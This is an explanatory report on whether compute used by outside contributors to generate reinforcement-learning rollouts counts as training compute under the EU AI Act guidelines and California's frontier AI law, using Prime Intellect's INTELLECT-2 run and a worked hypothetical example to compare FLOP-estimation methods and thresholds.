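# Who is charged with the compute when outsiders generate rollouts for someone else's model

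## How can outsiders do most of the work of training someone else's model?

A large language model is a program that continues text, one word or fragment of a word (a token) at a time. Its weights, which are billions of numbers, determine how likely each next token is, and training adjusts them. Until recently, one developer did all of the training on machines it controlled, and legislators wrote the first AI laws with such a developer in mind. In a few projects since 2025, one party still adjusts the weights, but other people's machines do most of the computation needed for the adjustments. Several laws impose duties once a model's training has used a certain amount of computation, so it matters whether the outside work counts toward that amount and, if it does, who is responsible for it.

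### Two kinds of training work

Training usually starts with pre-training, in which the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text and the developer corrects its weights slightly for every error. The machines doing this have to exchange their corrections constantly, so developers put them in data centres with very fast connections.

Reinforcement learning comes later and works by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a scoring rule gives the attempt a number (the reward), and the training procedure makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. The variant relevant here uses tasks whose results a computer can check without a human judge, such as solving a mathematics problem with a known answer or writing a program that has to pass a set of tests. The policy is the current version of the model being trained. A rollout is one complete attempt by the policy, recorded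 so that it can be scored and trained on. The base model is the already trained model that reinforcement learning starts from.

Generating a rollout only requires running the model, as a chatbot service does when it answers a question. Machines can generate rollouts independently of one another, and each needs much less memory than a machine that computes corrections to the weights. Rollouts can therefore come from thousands of scattered machines while the updating stays in one place. The coordinator is the party that sets the tasks, updates the policy and sends out the new weights. A contributor is any outside party whose hardware generates rollouts, whether a volunteer, a paid participant or a cloud company.

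All this work is measured in FLOPs. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. Rollout compute is the number of FLOPs used to generate rollouts, including rollouts the coordinator later throws away. Update compute is the number used to turn rollouts into changes to the weights.

Legislators chose training compute as a regulatory trigger for mostly practical reasons. More compute has tended to produce more capable models, developers can estimate the figure before training begins, and only well-funded developers reach high values, so a threshold exempts small ones. The measure is crude because better methods get more capability from the same compute. Testing a model's capabilities would be more direct, but it can't be done until the model exists. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities once its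 training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, and its provider then has extra duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP.

In a hypothetical case, called the example run here, a company (the coordinator) starts from a base model that another company trained with 4×10^25 FLOP. The coordinator uses 1.2×10^25 FLOP on updates, and 10,000 contributors with equal shares use 5.4×10^25 on rollouts. The total is 1.06×10^26, just over California's threshold. Without the rollouts, it is 5.2×10^25, about half the threshold. The coordinator's own hardware did roughly 11% of the total, and each contributor did 5.4×10^21 FLOP, far below any threshold.

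### One cycle of INTELLECT-2

No run of that size with outside contributors is publicly known, but a smaller one is well documented. Prime Intellect, a start-up that builds tools for training models on scattered hardware, released INTELLECT-2 in May 2025. The company started with QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it further to improve its mathematics and programming. The paper *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes the system in enough detail to follow one cycle from start to finish.

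The cycle begins when the trainer, a cluster that the company trusts, publishes a new version of the weights. The file is 62 gigabytes. If every contributor downloaded it from the trainer, the trainer's connection would become the bottleneck, so relay servers distribute it in pieces, which lets contributors start downloading before a relay has the whole file. A broadcast took 14 minutes on average. Each contributor's machine then computes a checksum, a short fingerprint of the file, and compares it with the one the trainer published. If the two differ, the machine discards the file and tries to download the next version.

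Next the machine checks a central counter to find which training step still needs rollouts, and starts generating for that step. A formula picks its problems from a set of about 285,000, based on the machine's address, the step number and how many submissions the machine has already made for that step. Anyone checking the work can rerun the formula. Without this rule, contributors could pick easy problems or ones they had already completed.

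A training step requires 4,096 rollouts, with 16 answers to each of 256 prompts. The contributor's machine also scores each answer, giving 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, minus a deduction if it misses a requested length. For a programming task, this means running the code the model has just written.

The contributor uploads the rollouts with inference proofs, short records for checking whether the claimed model produced the text. Validators, which are also trusted machines, check a random sample of submissions, usually within a minute. If a file fails, the system penalises the sending machine and expels it from the pool.

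Accepted files go to the trainer, which uses GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) to grade each answer against the other answers to the same prompt. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25, ignoring the length deduction. In the simplest version of GRPO, each correct answer then has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, and the update makes the tokens of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. If all 16 are correct, or all 16 wrong, every advantage is zero and the group contributes almost nothing to the update. The trainer drops such groups and the contributors keep generating until the batch is full, so a step can take more than 4,096 attempts.

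The trainer uses each full batch to update the weights eight times, with 512 rollouts per update, and then publishes the new version. In the experiment with shorter answers, the trainer's part took about 22 minutes. After a broadcast, the contributors took about as long to deliver enough verified rollouts for a batch, so the trainer's hardware was rarely idle. Over the two main experiments, the contributors did about 4.5 times as much computation as the trainer, and the example run uses the same ratio.

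The finished model was only slightly better than its base. Its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 76.6 to 78.8, but its score on a test of following instructions fell from 83.4 to 81.5. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains to the extensive reinforcement learning QwQ-32B had already been through, which seems plausible. The run is good evidence that the division of labour works at this size, but rather weak evidence about how much capability it can add.

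### Why rollouts from old weights still work

INTELLECT-2 lets contributors keep generating rollouts with the weights they have until new ones arrive. The rollouts used for training at step 10, for example, come from the weights of step 8. In textbook reinforcement learning, every rollout comes from the current policy, so contributors would have to wait while the trainer computed an update, and then another 14 minutes while the new weights reached them.

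Rollouts from a slightly outdated policy harm training less than one might expect, partly because the trainer makes very small corrections and caps their size, so the policy changes little from one step to the next. The reward also depends on the answer, not on which version of the model wrote it. Jaghouar and colleagues argue that a slightly outdated policy still produces reasoning that reaches the right result, and that this reasoning remains valid training material.

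GRPO contains a safeguard against large jumps, though in INTELLECT-2 it does not deal with the delay. For each token the trainer computes a ratio,

π_new(token) / π_ref(token),

the probability of the token under the weights it is now adjusting, divided by its probability under a reference version. Once the ratio has gone past 1.2 for a token in a good answer, or below 0.8 for a token in a bad one, that token stops pushing the weights any further. The obvious reference would be the version that wrote the rollout. INTELLECT-2 uses the version at the start of the current step. The ratio therefore limits how far a single step can move the policy, and nothing in it allows for the two steps by which the rollout is already out of date. The system simply tolerates that gap.

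Before the main run, the team tested whether training could tolerate delays. They repeated DeepScaleR, an existing synchronous training run on mathematics for a model with 1.5 billion weights, with delays of up to four steps. Rewards followed the same course as in the synchronous baseline even at the longest delay. However, the test model was about a twentieth of the size of INTELLECT-2 and worked with texts of at most 2,048 tokens, compared with about 32,000 in the main run. The main run kept to a delay of two steps.

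*ECHO-2* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) later tested how much delay training can tolerate, using a model with 8 billion weights and maximum delays of 3, 4, 6 and 11 steps. Scores stayed within about 5% of the synchronous baseline with delays of up to six steps, but training became unstable at eleven. These limits do not apply directly to INTELLECT-2, because each of its steps contains eight corrections to the weights, compared with two in ECHO-2. ECHO-2's trainer discards any rollout older than the limit, and INTELLECT-2 typically discarded rollouts from outdated weights too, so some of the contributors' computation is never used to update the model.

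### What was open and what stayed central

Anyone could contribute a machine, but only to generate rollouts. Four RTX 3090 graphics cards were enough, according to Prime Intellect's launch announcement, *INTELLECT-2*. These consumer cards have 24 gigabytes of memory each, so four can just about hold the model's 62 gigabytes of weights and the working data. A much larger model would not fit, and contributors would have to split each copy across several machines.

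The trainer, validators, relays and orchestrator (the server that admits contributors and assigns work) all ran on trusted machines. A newcomer's software checked the hardware, registered the machine on a decentralised ledger and waited for a signed invitation from the orchestrator. Once invited, the machine regularly reported that it was still running. The company could use the orchestrator to see which machines were active, read their logs and restart their tasks. Jaghouar and colleagues list this centralisation as a limitation and planned to replace it with a peer-to-peer network. They had also considered letting contributors pass the weights to one another, but rejected this because it would have revealed participants' internet addresses and exposed them to attack.

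Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish distributed training, which spreads a run over several computing clusters, from decentralised training, which uses hardware contributed by a community. Policy debates often conflate the two. INTELLECT-2's rollouts were decentralised in this sense, but its updates were as centralised as any ordinary developer's, so a regulator looking for a responsible party would have had a place to start.

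### Four arrangements

Outsiders can come to generate rollouts in quite different ways. Differences in payment, control and record-keeping probably matter more for deciding who is responsible than technical differences do.

| Arrangement | Who pays for the rollouts | Who controls the weights | Who keeps records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented cloud machines | The coordinator, by the hour | The coordinator | The cloud company for machine-hours, the coordinator for the jobs |
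| Paid nodes that anyone can run | The coordinator, for accepted work | The coordinator issues each version, and every node holds a copy | The coordinator, sometimes with a public ledger |
| Volunteers | The volunteers, in hardware and electricity | The coordinator issues each version, and every volunteer holds a copy | The coordinator, if anyone |
| Peers that each train their own model | Each peer | Each peer, for its own model | Each peer, for itself |

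INTELLECT-2 belongs mainly in the second row because its design included rewards for valid batches and penalties for invalid ones. A cloud company in the first row has solid billing records, but they show only the hours used on a type of machine. From those hours, the company cannot tell whether its customer was generating rollouts or answering ordinary users' questions. The last row has no coordinator, and peers may pass rollouts to one another, so one person's computation may help train many people's models.

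The copies in the second and third rows are hard to avoid. A machine cannot generate rollouts without the weights, unless several machines each hold part of them, so a coordinator that recruits strangers is in effect giving the model away as it trains. Prime Intellect intended to publish INTELLECT-2 anyway. A company that wants to keep its best model secret has a strong reason to prefer rented machines, and very large runs with outside rollouts seem more likely to use those than a crowd of hobbyists.

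### Where such projects stand in late 2026

Prime Intellect trained its own next model on a single managed cluster rather than with a crowd. *INTELLECT-3*, the company's November 2025 announcement of the 106-billion-weight model, describes two months of work on 512 Nvidia H200 processors. The base model again came from another company, this time the Chinese developer Z.ai. Training and rollout generation were still separate. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-3*, describe a trainer and a pool of rollout machines on different processors, with an orchestrator between them. They update the weights while a rollout is under way, so one attempt can start under one version of the policy and finish under another, and they discard attempts that span too many versions. They designed the rollout pool so that it could extend over several clusters. The wider community's contribution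 was tasks, supplied through a public library of training environments.

Since then the company has turned to selling the infrastructure. According to Sacra's investor profile, *Prime Intellect*, its managed training service, Lab, became generally available in May 2026. Palazzolo's *Neocloud Prime Intellect Acquires Startup To Speed Up Inference* calls it a neocloud, one of the newer companies that rent out computing power for AI. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, October 2026) describes a software project that used more than 2,000 AI agents and 200 billion tokens on the company's hosted systems. It lists reinforcement learning among the uses the company is building those systems for. A customer who trains a model on Lab looks like the coordinator, and Prime Intellect like the cloud company, although Prime Intellect also provides the software that updates the weights.

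Chen and colleagues also used scattered rollout machines, and argued that doing so saves money. They ran the trainer on four A100 data-centre processors, listed at $3.06 an hour each, and the rollouts on RTX 5090 consumer cards, listed at $0.35. They estimated that reaching the same accuracy on competition mathematics cost 33% to 36% less than doing everything in the data centre. They calculated this from public rental prices and used models with only 4 and 8 billion weights, so the saving at larger scale is uncertain. Their rollout machines also forward new weights to each other, a job done by trusted relays in INTELLECT-2.

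They also give a rule for how much outside capacity a run needs if the trainer is never to wait:

κ · T_train ≥ T_bcast + κ · R / μ

Here κ is the number of training steps between two broadcasts, T_train the time per step, T_bcast the time per broadcast, R the number of rollouts per step, and μ the number of rollouts that all contributors together deliver per unit of time. Suppose a step takes 20 minutes, new weights go out every second step, and they take 10 minutes to arrive. The contributors then have 30 minutes to produce the rollouts for two steps. At 4,096 rollouts per step, they must deliver about 273 a minute. To apply the rule, the coordinator has to measure what each machine delivers, so it knows its contributors' output fairly well in rollouts, but not in FLOP.

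The grail system, built for the blockchain network Bittensor, is closer to the original open model. Participants generate rollouts for rewards in the network's tokens, validators check the rollouts, and a trainer updates the policy. Larger firms have at least considered paying the public for computing power. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Patent Proposes Paying Gamers to Let AI Train* (2026) describes a Microsoft patent on using idle graphics cards in gaming PCs for AI training, with possible rewards for the owners, though the patent does not commit Microsoft to doing this.

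CrowdGPT, a volunteer project from 2026, sounds similar, but its volunteers do a different kind of work. According to *Crowd-v1*, the description that accompanies the project's first model, participants download about 658 million weights with random starting values and train them together from scratch. A model with random weights cannot write a coherent sentence or solve a problem, so the volunteers have no useful rollouts to generate. The description does not specify whether their machines send back corrections or revised weights, but either way their computation is part of updating the model.

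## How much compute is in the rollouts, and how is it measured?

Developers generally estimate the number of operations in a training run, rather than counting them, from either the number of tokens the model processed or the hardware it ran on. The two estimates usually agree fairly well for ordinary pre-training, but for rollouts they can differ by a factor of ten. A difference that large can determine whether a model exceeds a compute threshold.

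### What a token costs

A dense model uses all its weights for every token, and each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. A model with N weights therefore needs about 2N FLOP to process a token in a forward pass. A rollout requires only forward passes. INTELLECT-2 has 32 billion weights, so it needs about 6.4×10^10 FLOP per token. Tokens in the prompt take about as much compute as tokens in the answer, because the model has to process them too.

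Training on a token also requires a backward pass, which works out how the weights should change. At each layer, the trainer calculates how the error depends on the layer's weights and on its inputs. It needs the second result to continue to the previous layer. Each calculation takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes 4N operations. Adding the forward pass gives 6N per trained token, the figure used in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) and most other work on the subject.

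For a whole run, the compute is

C ≈ 2N · G + 6N · T

where G is the number of tokens processed in generating rollouts and T the number used for updates. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) uses this formula to compare training methods at equal compute. G includes discarded rollouts, and a token counts again in T each time the trainer goes over it. Dividing rollout compute by update compute gives G/(3T). If the trainer uses every generated token exactly once, the contributors do only a third as much computation as the trainer.

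Many trainers use more than 6N of compute per token. Some recipes compare the policy with a frozen reference model to limit drift, which takes another forward pass. Some also recalculate, in a separate pass, how likely the policy was to write each token. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) puts GRPO's total compute, including generation, at 8N per rollout token without a reference model and 10N with one. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gives 12N when the recalculation is separate. In that case, the trainer does 10N and whoever generates the rollouts does only 2N.

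A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its weights, so N has to be the number of active weights. INTELLECT-3 uses 12 billion of its 106 billion weights per token, according to Senghaas and colleagues, so generating a token takes about 2.4×10^10 FLOP. Using all 106 billion would overstate the compute almost ninefold.

Long texts require extra compute that 2N leaves out. The model compares each new token with all the tokens before it, an operation called attention, which takes more work as the text grows. By the layer formulas in *Estimation*, a methods page from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI training, the extra compute per token is about 4 × preceding tokens × model width × number of layers. QwQ-32B has 64 layers and a width of 5,120. In a rollout of 8,000 tokens, the average token has about 4,000 before it, so attention adds about 8% to the 2N.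 In a rollout of 32,000 tokens, it adds about a third. This correction can matter for long rollouts even though it hardly matters in pre-training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts attention at only about 2% of pre-training compute for Beam, a recent mixture-of-experts model.

### The Commission's two methods

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let providers estimate training compute either way. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

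The architecture-based method multiplies the number of full passes, each a forward and a backward pass, by the number of operations in each. For large dense language models, this reduces to 6 × weights × training tokens. In one of the Commission's examples, training a model with 3.8 billion weights on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5×10^22 FLOP.

The hardware-based method multiplies four quantities:

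compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation

In another example, a developer used Nvidia H100 processors for 370,000 chip-hours. The H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second, and the Commission assumes 50% utilisation, which gives about 6.5×10^23 FLOP. If the number of chips changes during the run, the provider calculates the compute for each period separately and adds up the results.

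Whichever method a provider chooses, it must document its assumptions, and the estimate must in its best judgement be accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The margin applies to the total, so one component can have a larger error if the others are accurate enough.

Both methods need adjusting for rollouts. The architecture formula's factor of 6 assumes a backward pass, which rollouts don't have, so a coordinator that put all its generated tokens into the formula would count three times their actual compute. The guidelines also limit the formula to "large" models, so that attention is negligible, and define these as models with far more weights than one twelfth of the context length in tokens. This looks like a mistake, because a model with a billion weights would qualify at any context well below 12 billion tokens, which excludes practically nothing. The usual test compares the model's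 width with one twelfth of the context length. Under that test, QwQ-32B would need contexts well below 61,000 tokens, so the 32,000 that INTELLECT-2 allowed is borderline.

Number format complicates the hardware method, though less than utilisation does. The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision, but many chips have about twice the peak speed in an 8-bit format as in a 16-bit one. *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026), a set of experiments by the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes generating in 8 bits and training in 16 as a common arrangement. The correct peak speed to use can therefore differ between the contributors and the trainer, even if both have the same type of chip.

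### Why rollouts use so little of a chip

A model generates one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the weights from memory. An H100 can read about 3,350 gigabytes per second, so reading INTELLECT-2's 62 gigabytes of weights takes about 18 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes about 0.06 milliseconds at peak speed. A chip working on a single rollout would therefore use less than half a percent of its peak arithmetic speed.

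Operators avoid most of this waste by generating many rollouts at once, so that each time the chip reads the weights, it produces a token for every rollout. But each rollout also needs its own cache of intermediate results for the text so far. The chip has to read these caches too, and their size limits how many rollouts fit in memory. *EfficientRollout* (2026) models generation speed by comparing the time for arithmetic with the time for moving weights and caches. Reading a prompt or training on a finished rollout is much more efficient because the chip can process all the tokens in parallel.

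Rollouts of unequal length waste more time. *RollPacker* (2025) describes processors falling idle as short answers finish, while the batch waits for the longest. In measurements from *History Rhymes* (2025), the first processor to finish sat idle for about 76% of the rollout phase. INTELLECT-2's contributors avoided most of this waiting because they could move on to new problems, but they still had the memory bottleneck.

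In *RLBoost*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) timed reinforcement learning on chips that alternated between generating and training, and found that generation took up to 73% of the time. If each token was generated once and trained on once, generation accounted for only a quarter of the operations. In that case, by a rough calculation, the chips did about eight times as many operations per second while training as while generating. Any extra passes by the trainer would increase that ratio.

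Large distributed training runs typically reach 30% to 50% of peak speed, according to Epoch AI, although Beam reached only 21% in pre-training. If the trainer runs at 40% of peak and generation runs at an eighth of that rate, generation reaches 5%. A coordinator that assumed 50%, as in the Commission's examples, would then overstate its rollout compute tenfold, and one that assumed peak speed would overstate it twentyfold.

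Even a measured utilisation figure can mislead, because monitoring software commonly reports how busy a chip is, not how much of its peak arithmetic speed it reaches. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) notes that the busyness figure can stay high while the share of peak speed falls, because a chip waiting for memory still counts as busy. *RollPacker* recorded about 80% on a busyness measure at the start of generation. Using that figure in the Commission's formula would give far too many operations.

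With thousands of strangers' machines, the coordinator would need the right utilisation figure for each one. Utilisation depends on the card, its memory, the software, the length of the rollouts and whatever else the owner is running. The coordinator may also change utilisation on purpose. In the launch announcement for INTELLECT-2, Jaghouar and colleagues describe assigning weaker machines shorter answers to generate so that all the machines finish in similar times.

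Simple averages can give the wrong total when a pool mixes different types of hardware. Suppose a pool has one data-centre chip with a peak of 1,000 trillion FLOP per second, running at 20% utilisation, and nine consumer cards with a peak of 100 trillion each, running at 5%. Together they perform 245 trillion FLOP per second. The Commission's formula uses an average peak weighted by the number of units, which is 190 trillion here. If the coordinator multiplies this by ten units and by the plain average utilisation of 6.5%, it gets about 124 trillion, half the true figure. It would get the right total by weighting utilisation by peak speed or by calculating each type of machine separately.

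Counting tokens avoids nearly all of these problems, and Epoch AI prefers counting operations whenever the details are available. The coordinator knows the model's size and receives the text of every submitted rollout, but it may not receive unfinished ones. In one run by Chen, Cheang and Patel, the system started more rollouts than it needed and discarded 60% of all those it started, either because they had failed or because they were unfinished when the batch was full. In such a system, a coordinator that counts only submitted rollouts would miss a good deal of computation unless contributors also report their partial attempts.

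### What 4.5 to 1 means

INTELLECT-2 used 4.5 times as much compute for rollouts as for updates, a surprisingly high ratio that the paper elsewhere rounds to 4. By the token formula, G/(3T) = 4.5, so the contributors must have generated 13.5 tokens for every token the trainer used.

Discarded rollouts could explain some of the high ratio. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) attributes it to the filter that removes groups of answers with identical rewards. But each training step used 4,096 rollouts, once each. For the filter to explain the whole ratio, contributors would have had to generate about 55,000 rollouts per step and have more than nine in ten discarded, assuming the discarded rollouts were about as long as the others.

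That is a lot compared with other runs. In one run by Chen, Cheang and Patel, the model solved 55% of problems on every attempt and so learned nothing from them. Discarding all of these would mean generating a little over two tokens for each one trained on. INTELLECT-2 may have had a higher share of easy problems. The team had removed those that a much weaker 7-billion-weight model solved more than 75% of the time, but many of the rest would have been easy for QwQ-32B too. However, the length deduction would normally give sixteen correct answers of different lengths slightly different rewards, so a filter on the full reward would remove very few groups. The paper does not specify whether the filter used the full reward or only the part for correctness.

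The ratio can exceed 13.5. In the baseline run of *Divergent Paths* (2026), an 8-billion-weight model learning customer-service tasks processed 2.49 billion tokens to generate rollouts and trained on 0.108 billion, a ratio of 23. Generation made up 89% of the FLOP. Filtering explains a factor of at most about 2.5, because the filter kept at least 8 of every 20 groups. Most of the rest probably comes from the many turns in each conversation, since the count includes the text the model reads before each reply. INTELLECT-2's mathematics and programming problems had one prompt and one answer, so rereading can't have added much to its ratio.

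The 4.5 could instead reflect hardware time, converted to FLOP at peak speed. The ratio would then include the poor use of chips during generation. If no rollouts were discarded, the trainer's utilisation would have to be 13.5 times the contributors'. That is more than the factor of eight from *RLBoost*, but *History Rhymes* reports that generation takes 84% to 91% of the time, which would imply a factor of roughly 16 to 30 if both stages used the same chips. Low utilisation and discarded rollouts could also explain the ratio together. With a utilisation factor of eight, discarding 40% of rollouts would be enough.

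Some developers compare the two stages this way. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that a run with a 32-billion-weight model used about 5 times as much compute for generation as for training, measured by GPU utilisation. The model was the same size as INTELLECT-2 and the ratio is close to INTELLECT-2's 4.5, which is suggestive but proves little.

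The trainer's extra work makes a literal reading harder to defend. INTELLECT-2's trainer recalculated the token probabilities because those from the generation software were numerically unstable. It also applied a penalty that normally requires a reference model. If the team counted a forward pass for each as training compute, the trainer used 10N per token, and a ratio of 4.5 would require 22.5 generated tokens per trained token.

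Jaghouar and colleagues do not explain how they counted FLOP. Some combination of filtering and hardware-time measurement seems more likely than filtering alone. They also expect rollouts to take a growing share of compute as tasks get harder and useful attempts become rarer, which doesn't depend on the exact figure.

### How large INTELLECT-2 was

The paper does not give a total in FLOP, but we can estimate one from the batch size if we assume that the main run had 200 steps and that rollouts averaged 8,000 tokens. Both numbers are guesses. The requested lengths ranged from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens, and the model did not learn to follow them strictly. Contributors took about 29 minutes after a broadcast to fill a batch in this run, so 200 steps would take at least four days, which fits within the two weeks the team spent on all its experiments.

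The trainer then processed 4,096 × 8,000 × 200 ≈ 6.6×10^9 tokens. At 6 × 32 billion FLOP per token, the updates took about 1.3×10^21 FLOP. If we take the 4.5 ratio of rollout to update compute literally, the rollouts took about 5.7×10^21 FLOP, and the total is about 7×10^21. If the trainer used every generated token once, the rollouts took only 4×10^20 FLOP, and the total is 1.7×10^21. Doubling either the number of steps or the average length doubles all these figures.

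The available hardware doesn't rule out the higher figure. Performing 5.7×10^21 FLOP in four days takes about 1.6×10^16 operations per second. According to Epoch AI, over 800 machines took part. If all of them had run the whole time, each would have averaged about 2×10^13 operations per second, or about 2% of the peak of an H100. Fewer machines were probably active at any one time, but many had several processors.

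On any of these assumptions, INTELLECT-2 used little compute compared with the pre-training of its base model. Alibaba pre-trained Qwen 2.5, the base of QwQ-32B, on about 18 trillion tokens, which comes to roughly 3.5×10^24 FLOP at 6N FLOP per token. INTELLECT-2 added about 0.2% to that, and the total stays below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

### The numbers in the example run

The example run applies the same proportions at a scale large enough for the law to be relevant. Suppose the policy has 100 billion active weights and the coordinator trains on 20 trillion tokens. The update compute is then 6 × 10^11 × 2×10^13 = 1.2×10^25 FLOP. With 13.5 generated tokens per trained token, the contributors generate 270 trillion tokens, and the rollout compute is 2 × 10^11 × 2.7×10^14 = 5.4×10^25 FLOP. The other company's base model adds 4×10^25 FLOP, for a total of 1.06×10^26. The example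 assumes that the 4.5 ratio of rollout to update compute is a ratio of operations, though the figure may have meant something else for INTELLECT-2.

The same run can look very different if the coordinator counts differently or if fewer rollouts go to waste:

| Case | Rollout compute | Update compute | Total with base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example run: 2N per generated token, 6N per trained token | 5.4×10^25 | 1.2×10^25 | 1.06×10^26 |
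| The coordinator adds reference-model and probability passes to the updates | 5.4×10^25 | 2.0×10^25 | 1.14×10^26 |
| The coordinator wrongly applies 6N to generated tokens | 1.62×10^26 | 1.2×10^25 | 2.14×10^26 |
| The coordinator uses hardware time and assumes 50% utilisation where the truth is 5% | 5.4×10^26 | 1.2×10^25 | 5.92×10^26 |
| A different run, in which the trainer uses every generated token once | 4×10^24 | 1.2×10^25 | 5.6×10^25 |

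All five totals are far above the European threshold, so the choice of method matters mainly at California's threshold of 10^26. If its rollout compute were only 11% lower, the example run would be exactly at that threshold. The Commission's 30% margin, which is not part of California's law, would allow a true value from about 7.4×10^25 to 1.38×10^26.

Each contributor's share is 5.4×10^21 FLOP, nearly as much as the higher estimate for all of INTELLECT-2's contributors combined. A server with eight H100s running at 10% of peak would need about eleven weeks to supply that much. At the average speed estimated for INTELLECT-2's machines, a contributor would need more than eight years. The contributors in the example therefore resemble small companies or rented servers more than people with a few gaming cards.

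The base model's training compute, which neither the coordinator nor the contributors supplied, may be the least certain component. If the model's developer hasn't published the figure, the coordinator has to rely on an outside estimate. Epoch AI gives even its most confident category of estimates a 90% interval of a factor of three in either direction. For an estimate of 4×10^25, that interval runs from 1.3×10^25 to 1.2×10^26, and at the upper end the base model would be over California's threshold before anyone had generated a rollout.

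## Do rollouts count as training compute, and toward which model?

The example run uses 5.2×10^25 FLOP without its rollouts and 1.06×10^26 with them. The figure that counts legally depends on how each law defines training compute. This question was minor when legislators drafted the first definitions. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimate that fine-tuning Meta's largest Llama 3 model took about 1% as much compute as pre-training it. For DeepSeek-R1, an early Chinese reasoning model, they estimate that everything after pre-training took roughly 20% of the total. In the example run, updates and rollouts together account for 62%.

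### Two definitions in one annex

Annex A.1 of the European Commission's guidelines defines training compute in two ways. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it is the total compute "directly contributing to parameter updates" (here, the update definition). For a model with systemic risk, and for determining whether a model has it, training compute is the cumulative compute used to train the model (here, the cumulative definition).

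The update definition is used for the 10^23 FLOP threshold, above which the Commission normally treats a model that can generate text, speech, images or video as general-purpose. The cumulative definition is used for the 10^25 FLOP threshold. A provider near either threshold may therefore have to calculate two different figures for the same model.

Sources give different dates for the current guidelines. The official download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives 18 July 2025 as the publication date. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm update, dates them to 28 April 2026 in one passage and 18 July 2026 in another. The content it describes matches the 2025 text, including the 10^23 threshold, so a wrong date seems more likely than a revision. A later formal adoption could also explain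 the 2026 dates, because in July 2025 the Commission approved only the content of a draft.

### Does a rollout directly contribute to an update?

The argument against counting rollouts as training compute is that a contributor's machine only produces text. The trainer computes all the weight updates in its own passes over that text, and could do the same with text from a book. If the word "directly" excludes any compute, the compute used to generate training text is an obvious candidate.

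The structure of the annex supports the same reading. The Commission mentions the generation of synthetic data (training data written by a model) only when it explains the cumulative definition, which tells providers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and "in particular" compute that directly contributes to updates. Direct contributions are thus only part of the cumulative total. If they already included data generation, the cumulative definition would have much less to add.

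The case in favour relies on the mathematics of reinforcement learning. In its basic form, the trainer wants to move the weights in the direction

∇J = E[ A(y) · ∇ log π(y) ], with y drawn from π

where π is the policy, y a rollout, π(y) the probability that the policy writes it, and A(y) its advantage, as in GRPO. E stands for the average over everything the policy might write. Nobody can calculate that average exactly, so the trainer estimates it from a sample of the policy's own rollouts. Generating the sample is then a step in calculating the update. The trainer's own forward pass doesn't change any weights either, and everyone counts it.

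Erben and colleagues support this broader reading. They propose counting a computation if it updates the final model's weights, or if it creates training inputs that are specific to the model and depend on its current state. Reinforcement learning meets the second condition when the model's outputs become its next training data. Their main example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which learned by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4×10^13 FLOP and training on that move took about 10^11, so counting only the updates would miss more than 99% of the compute.

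Erben and colleagues argue for including AlphaGo Zero's games because the positions would have lost much of their value for training a different model. This argument is weaker for language models, because a correct solution to a mathematics problem is ordinary text that other models can learn from. Erben and colleagues reach a different result for Tülu, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. In one stage of its training, models write answers to a set of prompts, another model grades them, and the developers train Tülu on pairs of better and worse answers. Erben and colleagues classify the answers as reusable data and leave out the compute for writing them, even though some come from the model being trained.

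Rollouts in INTELLECT-2 fall between these cases. As in AlphaGo Zero, the policy generated them while it was learning. But the version that generated them was two steps old, and the trainer recalculated the token probabilities itself. The more delay and recalculation a system allows, the more its rollouts resemble an ordinary dataset.

On balance, the narrow reading fits the wording of the update definition better. The broad reading is still defensible, because Erben and colleagues use almost the same phrase about parameter updates for their own, broader concept, and JRC (2025) confirms that the experts' work informed the guidelines.

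Counting rollouts changes whether a model crosses the 10^23 FLOP threshold only if the model is small. For example, if a developer starts from a base model of 5×10^22 FLOP and adds 2×10^22 of updates and 9×10^22 of rollouts, the total is 7×10^22 on the narrow reading, which excludes rollouts, and 1.6×10^23 on the broad reading, which includes them. This report's example run is far above the threshold on both readings. Counting rollouts could have a larger effect on who counts as the model's provider, because the European Commission's *General FAQ* sets the limit for modifying someone else's model at one third of its original training compute. In this report's example run, updates alone come to 30% of the original compute, and updates with rollouts come to 165%.

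### When the trainer keeps ten samples out of 100

Under the cumulative definition, the case for counting rollouts is much stronger. Recital 111 of the AI Act, part of the explanatory text before the articles, lists pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning among the activities whose compute counts. The Commission adds that a provider training on synthetic data that is not publicly accessible should count the forward passes used to generate it, including those for data the provider discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 should count the compute for all 100, because finding those 10 required generating the full set.

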